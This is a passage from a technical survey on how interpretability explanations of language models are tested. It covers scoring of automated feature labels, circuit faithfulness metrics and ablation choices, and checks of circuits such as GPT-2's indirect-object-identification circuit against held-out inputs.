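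4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless.

The second model, called the simulator, takes the place of the limited user in a simulatability study, so the score depends partly on how good the simulator is. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that the same labels got higher simulation scores on average when the simulator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

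A label might also help a language model in a way that means nothing to people. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues checked for this by confirming that people prefer high-scoring labels. This is somewhat reassuring, but a preference is evidence that a label is plausible rather than faithful.

Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, and that most of the neurons with these high-scoring labels were "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues later repeated the test with a weaker simulator and got averages of about 0.10 to 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could label well, which raised the average there from 0.147 to 0.718. But the search selected directions because they were easy to describe,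 and that is not evidence that the network uses them.

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test as well. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the network's output moved. With *D* as the average distance between the altered and the normal output probabilities, the score is

1 − *D*(simulated activations) / *D*(the neuron's average activation)

A label scores 1 if substituting the simulated values leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if they preserve it no better than a constant would. This score gives more weight to errors that affect the network's output. It took too much computation to use widely, so the researchers relied mostly on the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

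### High-scoring labels that are wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored 0.8 or more (the top 0.6%), and tested each as a claim about when the neuron activates. They treated a label as a set of strings, so "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and so on. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label.

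They report two proportions:

- precision, the share of the text fitting the label on which the neuron activates;
- recall, the share of the text activating the neuron that fits the label.

Even among the highest-scoring labels, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations did not happen, and the labels missed half of the activations that did. The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A label's original score barely predicted how well it did (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a weak correlation less surprising.

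A label with these errors can still get a high score because of how the excerpts are chosen. According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a proportion *p* of all excerpts do, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. For a string found in one excerpt in a thousand, that is 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

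Other errors are hard to count because the labels are worded too loosely. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark, and there is no way to tell. They would prefer explanations in something like a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes a step in that direction by describing features in a structured language instead of free prose. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) makes the scoring stricter by instructing the language model judge to be conservative about vague labels such as "things" or "important words".

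### A rare feature

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 of a million excerpts. The 100 strongest activations are on suspension bridges, the next 500 on other bridges, the next 350 on ferries, tunnels and fords, and the last 50 on text with no obvious connection. A model shown only the strongest activations will propose the label "suspension bridges". Assume that 20 other excerpts mention suspension bridges without activating the feature, and that broader labels have more such exceptions.

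| Label | Excerpts that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspension bridges" | 120 | 100 | 83% | 10% | 55% |
| "Bridges" | 800 | 600 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| "Ways of crossing water" | 1,900 | 950 | 50% | 95% | 97.5% |

All three labels will almost certainly be right about all ten excerpts in a test that uses the five strongest excerpts and five random ones. Each label is wrong on at most 1,000 excerpts in a million, so the chance that the five random excerpts expose an error in a given label is at most 0.5%. The test therefore can't distinguish a label with 10% recall from one with 95%.

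The last column shows a different test, with 100 excerpts from the full range of activations and 100 inactive excerpts chosen at random. The narrow label does poorly on this test, missing 90 of the 100 active excerpts. The broadest label looks nearly perfect, although the feature stays inactive on half of the text that fits it. The test misses this error because the feature is so rare that a random inactive excerpt almost never mentions a ferry or a bridge. A tester has to look for text that fits the label to catch it, as Huang and colleagues did.

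The best label for a feature depends on how the label will be used. Someone searching for every passage that activates the feature needs a label with high recall, while someone predicting whether the feature will activate on a given sentence about bridges needs one with high precision.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues designed cheaper tests for the labels of sparse autoencoder features. They argue that a label should mainly distinguish text that activates a feature from text that doesn't, since a feature is inactive nearly all the time. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts which of several excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Both tests cost less than a fifth as much as simulation.

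The tests reveal different mistakes. EleutherAI, the research group behind them, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall. Paulo and colleagues note that a label with the right tokens but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Another of their tests, surprisal scoring, measures how much better a language model predicts a passage when given the label than when given a fixed dummy label. This is close to measuring how much an explanation helps a user compared with having none.

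Paulo and colleagues found the trade-off in the table when they drew examples from the whole range of activations. Labels written from the strongest activations were better at ruling out inactive text but often missed weaker activations. Labels written from the full range covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

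*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, casts doubt on scores for individual features. The researchers scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one step of the procedure at a time. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the differences are noise. They count anything under 0.5 as poor.

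| What they varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The model that writes the labels | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*(Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B)*

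Drawing new examples from the same text changed how the features ranked. For simulation and detection scoring, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This change was not visible in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady. The labels also stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed, so comparing labels would not reveal the change in ranking.

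Scores should vary somewhat with the text used, since a feature for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text. Small samples may explain part of this instability. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens from each collection, in which a rare feature would activate only a few times, whereas Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens. Larger samples might make the scores steadier, but many published labels come with only one score, computed from one sample.

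Fuzzing scores had agreed best with people's ratings, but fuzzing did badly even when only a label's wording changed. These results are compatible because a test's scores can agree with human judgement across a varied set of labels and still be too noisy to rank similar ones. However, this makes fuzzing a poor basis for choosing one feature over another.

In biology, feature labels can be checked without relying on a language model's judgement. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels features in a network that predicts protein structure, then compares the labels with existing annotations. A typical label names a type of amino acid and a structural or functional setting, and the study scores each part separately. Five claims about the setting failed, although two of those results were based on only four and seven activations. The language-model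 judge responded mostly to the type of amino acid. A single score would have hidden that some labels were right about the amino acid but wrong about the setting.

### From the activation to the output

None of these tests measures what the feature does once it is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might lead the model to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

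Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions on tasks whose answers depend on the labelled concept. For neurons labelled as about locations, the task was to complete prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". They covered four concepts, which make up about 27% of all labels. For each concept, they intervened on the highest-scoring neurons first, then added more and more of the others.

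On most tasks, the neurons with the best labels had no more effect than the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the layers did contain the information, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons held it. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task. This is partly due to using neurons as the units, since a concept spread over hundreds of them won't depend on any one. Even so, nobody could have used these labels to decide which neurons to edit.

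Features from sparse autoencoders are better candidates, and Paulo and colleagues found that some of them are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Across features, fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with scores for predicting the effects of interventions. A low score on the usual tests may therefore mean only that the label describes the activating text of a feature that is easier to describe by its effects.

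Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for features and neurons in four language models, checking them against both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences that should activate it. For the output test, they amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the network wrote text. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label.

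They also wrote labels based on how a feature affects the network's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the network's last activations into logits, then lists the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. These labels usually did better on the output test, while labels from activating text did better on the input test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both sources generally did best on both tests. Even so, the judge picked the right text only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream and 45–50% for features in MLP layers, compared with 33% for guessing.

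Both tests are lenient. A label can pass the input test even if the feature activates on only one of the five sentences, as long as it stays inactive on the others. All three labels for the imaginary bridge feature would probably pass. To pass the output test, a label only has to fit better than two random alternatives.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 features by hand, using labels that had passed testing. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The labels of the remaining 13 had no clear connection. For example, one feature's input label was "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", while its output label described concepts of self-reflection and purpose, so a user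 who had only one label would have had no reason to suspect the other.

In some dictionaries, up to 29% of features were dead, meaning they never activated on the reference text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output-side labels to build prompts for dead features, and activated 62% of those they sampled from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such inputs are unusual, so the results show that these features can activate, but not what they do in ordinary prose.

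### Whether the unit is a stable thing

A label could pass all of these tests and still falsely suggest that the network has a unit for bridges. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would approach such a set.

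A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *x* by

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is its activation (usually zero), *b* is a constant and *m* is the size of the dictionary. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*), where *S*(*f*) is a penalty that grows as more features are active or as they become more active. Researchers choose *m* and *λ*, and the features change with them.

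One such change is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate features for the letters, the digits and encoded text. This is fairly harmless because the narrower features don't contradict the broader one.

Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some transferred features duplicated existing ones and made the smaller dictionary's approximation of the layer worse, but others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest.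 One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary was noticeably less accurate on text containing that phrase.

Larger dictionaries can merge concepts as well as add missing ones, because merging can lower the penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square, but a dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and needs only one. The approximation is just as good and the penalty is lower, but no feature stands for blue by itself.

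Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini chose the right feature out of five 73% of the time. This result counts against treating "Einstein" as an indivisible unit. But the parts are not canonical either, since they come from another dictionary whose size the researchers chose, and together they account for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

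The sparsity penalty can also produce absorption, which is harder to notice. If a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", both should be active on "short". But the dictionary can lower its penalty by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. The label "words that begin with S" then looks right on almost everything but fails on "short", and nothing in the label suggests this exception. A random test would rarely include the word. Ablating the general feature would also leave the first-letter information in place on "short".

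Combining concepts can switch features off in other ways. Using artificial data with known features, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some units active for either of two features alone became inactive when both were present. The effect was mild, but a label tested on simple sentences may therefore have lower precision on complicated ones.

Even dictionaries of the same size may contain different features. Van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that this happens when sparse autoencoders are trained on identical data but start from different random weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

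Leask and colleagues respond to their own result by saying that features can be useful without being canonical. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist at all. But the claim that features are useful needs its own evidence. Van der Ben and colleagues mention successes in steering models and in detecting and reducing unwanted behaviour, but also studies in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods.

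The reply is reasonable as a defence of the labels. A feature is a fixed direction in a particular file, so its label refers to something definite, just as "head 9.9" does. Whether that direction responds to bridges, and what happens when someone amplifies it, do not depend on how another dictionary divides the activations. Two dictionaries can therefore both have faithful labels.

The reply does not cover claims about the network's own organisation. "GPT-2 small has a feature for Einstein" may be true of one dictionary and false of another. "Ablating this feature removes the network's information about bridges" is even riskier, because other features may have absorbed some of that information, and some of it may lie in the part of the activations the dictionary does not capture. To test that claim, a researcher has to ablate the feature and check whether the network can still answer questions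 about bridges.

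## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

Ablating a feature shows what the network loses without it. The standard way to test a circuit is to keep it, ablate everything else, and compare the result with the whole network. If the circuit performs the task, ablating the rest should make little difference.

### The faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by comparing the circuit's mean logit difference with the network's. Many researchers also subtract whatever preference remains when they ablate every component. With *F* as the mean logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the whole network and ∅ the network with everything ablated, the normalised faithfulness score is

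*f*(*C*) = [*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)] / [*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)]

Suppose the mean logit difference is 4.0 for the full network, 3.3 for the circuit, and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit's score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and a score of 1 means its mean logit difference equals the network's.

Scores can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that lower the logit of the correct name, such as the negative name movers, its logit difference might rise to 4.7 and its score to 1.2. This circuit does better at the task than the network, but it matches the network no more closely than a circuit that scores 0.8.

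Whether 1.2 is a good score depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that some researchers want the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects it, and that both groups use the same score. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore has two measures. Both rate a method of finding circuits rather than a single circuit, so they cover a range of sizes. With *C*ₖ as the circuit the method finds when it may keep a proportion *k* of the network's connections, they are

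CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) averages the scores of a method's circuits across sizes, with higher values being better, while CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance) averages how far those scores are from 1, with 0 being best. If the circuits score 0.8 at half of the sizes and 1.2 at the other half, the method's CPR is 1.0, the same as if they all scored 1, but its CMD is 0.2 instead of 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CMD when the aim is to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, so it is the more relevant measure here.

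*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer, because including them lowers *f* and so raises CMD. This is a fair objection to using CMD to rank methods. But a circuit that contains the opposing components without enough of the helpful ones does behave differently from the network, and a user needs to know that.

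Another limitation is that both measures give equal weight to every proportion of connections from 0 to 1. Circuits with at most 5% of the connections are the only ones a person could hope to read, but they account for only a twentieth of the range. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks with the open model Llama 3.1, and the second best on the other two.

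### Removing parts of the circuit as well

A smaller version of the IOI circuit shows why Wang and colleagues wanted more than a faithfulness score. It has 13 of the 26 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference differs from the network's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the cruder explanation scores better on faithfulness.

The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the network, then compares their logit differences. Without the name movers, the small circuit has no heads to copy "Mary" to the output, but the network keeps about 95% of its logit difference because the backup heads take over. If the small circuit's logit difference falls to zero, the gap between it and the network is about 3.4. The full circuit includes the backup heads, so its gap is much smaller, which reverses the ranking.

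But the circuit also fails when a search picks the heads to remove. Wang and colleagues built each set by repeatedly adding the head that most widened the gap between the circuit and the network. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. The small circuit did about as badly. The sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning, so they don't help identify what the circuit is missing.

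A circuit could pass the other tests by including nearly the whole network, so minimality requires that every part of the circuit be needed. A backup head may seem useless until the heads it backs up are gone, so for most heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the rest of the head's group.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then tested the same IOI circuit in different ways.

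| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from another three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
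| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of comparing two averages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues tested the connections at those positions, which is the test that best matches the hypothesis, and the median score was well over 100%.

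Averaging the logit differences before dividing can lead to a different conclusion from averaging the scores of individual sentences. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's average is 2.0 and the network's is 2.25, which gives a score of 89%. The scores for the separate sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A sentence can have a very high score when the network's logit difference is close to zero, because the score is divided by that difference. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The scores of ordinary sentences also varied widely, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

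The replacement values also help define the task. An average over three-name sentences keeps the information that the next word should be a name, while zero removes it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero if researchers want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name, and an average if they want only the mechanism that selects which name.

Even when a network's whole program is known, which connections count as part of the circuit can depend on how they are ablated. One example is a tiny network that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection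 isn't part of the circuit. But the network breaks if the value is replaced with zero, which suggests that the connection is essential.

More recent results confirm how much the choice matters. Zhang and colleagues tested the manual IOI circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. They replaced components with averages, values from other sentences, or, in optimal ablation, constants trained to keep the output close to the full network's.

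| IOI circuit | Size | Average | Value from another sentence | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With averages, Edge Pruning's circuit is the furthest from 1, but with values from another sentence it is the closest, and the manual circuit falls from second place to last. (The manual circuit's 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the original 87%, because Zhang and colleagues normalised the score and computed their own averages.)

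The choice between keeping nodes and keeping edges can make an even larger difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They tested each circuit first with only its own connections intact, then with all outgoing connections kept from any component where one of the circuit's connections starts. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second, more lenient test. A circuit can therefore get a high score mostly from connections that its diagram doesn't show.

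### Random circuits and worst cases

In 2024 two groups looked for tests that say more than a single average. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- equivalence, which requires the circuit and the network to have about the same chance of outscoring each other on a random input;
- independence, which requires that, once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's performance has no statistical relation to the whole network's;
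- minimality, which requires each connection in the circuit to matter more than connections from randomly added paths.

Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three tests. The four circuits found in trained networks all failed the equivalence test, and the IOI circuit also failed the other two. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its score.

Equivalence is an odd requirement, because a circuit that scores slightly below the network on every sentence fails, while one that scores far too high on half of them and far too low on the rest passes. Shi and colleagues intended these tests to be strict and added looser ones that compare a circuit with random circuits. The IOI circuit matched the network's behaviour more closely than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections, so it is far from arbitrary, even though it falls short of the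 strict tests.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They paired 1,000 task inputs with 1,000 inputs that supplied the replacement activations, and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the network's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match. For the IOI circuit the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Another GPT-2 small circuit, for completing a span of years with a later year, averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31, so its worst case was about as bad as the IOI circuit's average.

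The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guess that components outside the circuit become active in these contexts. Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations could come from a sentence with a different object and place. But a circuit that identifies who receives an object should still work for a gift as ordinary as a necklace.

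### Reproducing the network's mistakes

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on the IOI task that a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still do well on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a circuit chooses the same name as the network, separately for prompts the network gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The network was wrong on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

With averages as replacements, the manual circuit agreed with the network on 99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 15.2% of its errors. Overall agreement is therefore

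(99,116 × 0.995 + 884 × 0.152) / 100,000 = 98.8%

The last column of the table follows from the same calculation.

| IOI circuit | Faithfulness score | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

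The manual circuit agrees with the network on more prompts than EAP-IG's circuit does, but EAP-IG's reproduces almost three times as many of the network's errors. A rule that always gives the right answer would reproduce none of those errors, yet it would agree with the network on 99.1% of prompts, more than any of the four circuits.

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the network's errors. The manual circuit reproduces far fewer, because it usually gives the right name where the network gives the wrong one. It gets about 99.4% of all prompts right, slightly more than the network. The circuit is therefore a poor account of what GPT-2 small does when it fails, even though it is a good account of how to do the task.

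All three automated methods tried to match the network's full output probabilities, including on its errors, and none explicitly rewarded right answers, so their objective doesn't seem to explain the gap. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it either. Zhang and colleagues also used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the open model Gemma 2 gets 38.4% of one set of multiple-choice science questions wrong in the data used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The method's CMD on that task was 0.0547, which looks close to perfect.

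A better objection is that errors tend to have small margins. If the wrong name's logit is barely higher than the right name's, a small disturbance will change the network's answer, and any ablation is a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with right answers that had about the same margin (within 0.1 logits). They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

| IOI circuit and replacement | Gap on all prompts | Gap on matched prompts |
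|---|---|---|
| Manual, average | 84.3 points | 80.1 points |
| Manual, another sentence | 50.5 points | 31.3 points |
| EAP-IG, average | 57.4 points | 39.5 points |
| EAP-IG, another sentence | 46.4 points | 21.6 points |

The objection explains part of the gap, and more of it for some circuits than for others. With averages as replacements, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors, so close calls alone don't explain why it misses errors. Close calls explain more on the benchmark's science questions. For Llama 3.1, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those in the matched set, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced.

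A circuit can have a small gap because it reproduces right answers poorly. On a task that involves completing a Python function's documentation, the manual circuit's gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 points when the replacements came from another input instead of an average, mainly because its agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. EAP-IG did better on this task, reproducing 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers with averages. Circuits can therefore reproduce errors about as well as right answers, at least on a task that the network often gets wrong.

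Giving the network's errors more weight while searching for a circuit helps the circuit reproduce them, but reduces its agreement with the network on right answers. When errors made up half of the total weight, ACDC's circuits for IOI reproduced 37.0% of the errors instead of 9.3%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding parts to the manual circuit. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position for ones that would recover errors without losing many right answers, and chose 63. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Overall agreement barely reflected the improvement on errors, rising by only 31 prompts, or 0.12 percentage points, because the larger circuit reproduced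 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers.

Having more heads doesn't alone explain the result. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. The original circuit reproduced only 20% when its output was nudged towards the subject's name until it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit. But the search targeted errors directly, and the test sentences came from the same templates, so the 63 additions may not help with other kinds of sentence.

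Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which the three-step algorithm leaves out. In one example, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the network answers "Courtney". For the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through heads that were already in the circuit. These results make the guess about kisses and necklaces more plausible, though Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters.

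### What a pass supports

A high faithfulness score supports the conclusion that the circuit's average behaviour is close to the whole network's on prompts like those in the test, when everything outside the circuit is set to the stated replacement values. A user who needs the right name on most template sentences can rely on that, but one trying to explain a mistake can't unless the circuit makes the same mistake.

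We can extend the conclusion to the intact network only if we also assume that the rest of the network adds nothing important that varies between inputs. The effect of the object shows that this assumption is false for some IOI sentences. The ablation may also change how the remaining parts behave, as when the backup heads take over from the name movers, so a circuit can pass the test through a mechanism that the intact network hardly uses.

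A circuit can also pass these tests with the wrong labels on its heads. If someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "previous token" in the IOI diagram, the circuit would still recover 87% of the logit difference and get the same results for completeness, minimality and error reproduction. But the diagram would wrongly imply that heads in the early layers copy "Mary" to the output.

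## Predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs

One way to test an explanation is to use it to predict what the network will do on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation, and then run the network on them. Unlike ablation, which draws conclusions about a network from a changed version of it, this test leaves the network unchanged. If an explanation is faithful when the inferences it licenses are true, this is the most direct way to check the inferences about behaviour. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), researchers rarely test explanations this way and more often predict the effect of an intervention.

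### Writing the prediction down first

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the explanation and its interpretation, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. Choose inputs that nobody used to find or fit the explanation, and state how they differ from the ones used before.
3. Derive a prediction for each input from the explanation alone.
4. Record what some simpler methods predict for the same inputs.
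5. Run the unmodified network and compare.

The least demanding test uses held-out inputs of the same kind, such as IOI sentences from the same 15 templates with different names. It can detect an explanation that fits chance patterns in the original sample. Researchers normally score feature labels this way.

Changing the format of the task, for example by reordering the words or adding a sentence, is a harder test, even when the right answer is still clear. An explanation that describes the templates instead of the task will fail it. Such inputs are out-of-distribution for the explanation, though the network may have seen plenty of similar text in training.

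A network's behaviour is even harder to predict on inputs outside its own training distribution. Two networks can give the same outputs on all their training data and different outputs elsewhere, so predicting what a particular network will do requires knowing how it works, not just what task it was trained on.

A prediction is only impressive if it is more accurate than what people could have predicted without the explanation. For IOI, the obvious baseline is predicting the right answer every time, which matches GPT-2 small on over 99% of the template sentences. For predicting whether the network will make a mistake, one baseline is the probability the network gives its own answer, and another is a probe trained on activations that nobody has shown to matter to the answer. For predicting how several networks will differ, the baseline is what people could predict from how the developers trained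 them.

### When both names repeat

The three-step algorithm for IOI has nothing left to output when both names repeat, so such sentences are a natural test of it. For example, "Mary was happy" can be inserted just before John gives the drink. The most natural prediction is that the network will have no preference between the names, so the logit difference will be near zero and the wrong name will have the higher logit about half the time.

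Wang and colleagues tried similar sentences in their original study. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network gave the wrong name a higher logit 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, a control in which the algorithm still has an answer, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The algorithm correctly predicts which of the two additions does harm, while a vaguer theory that longer passages make the network less accurate does not. But the harm was less than half of what the algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

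In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) went further by running the circuit as well as the network on such sentences. They used 200 prompts in each of three formats. The third format adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary's name appears three times and John's twice.

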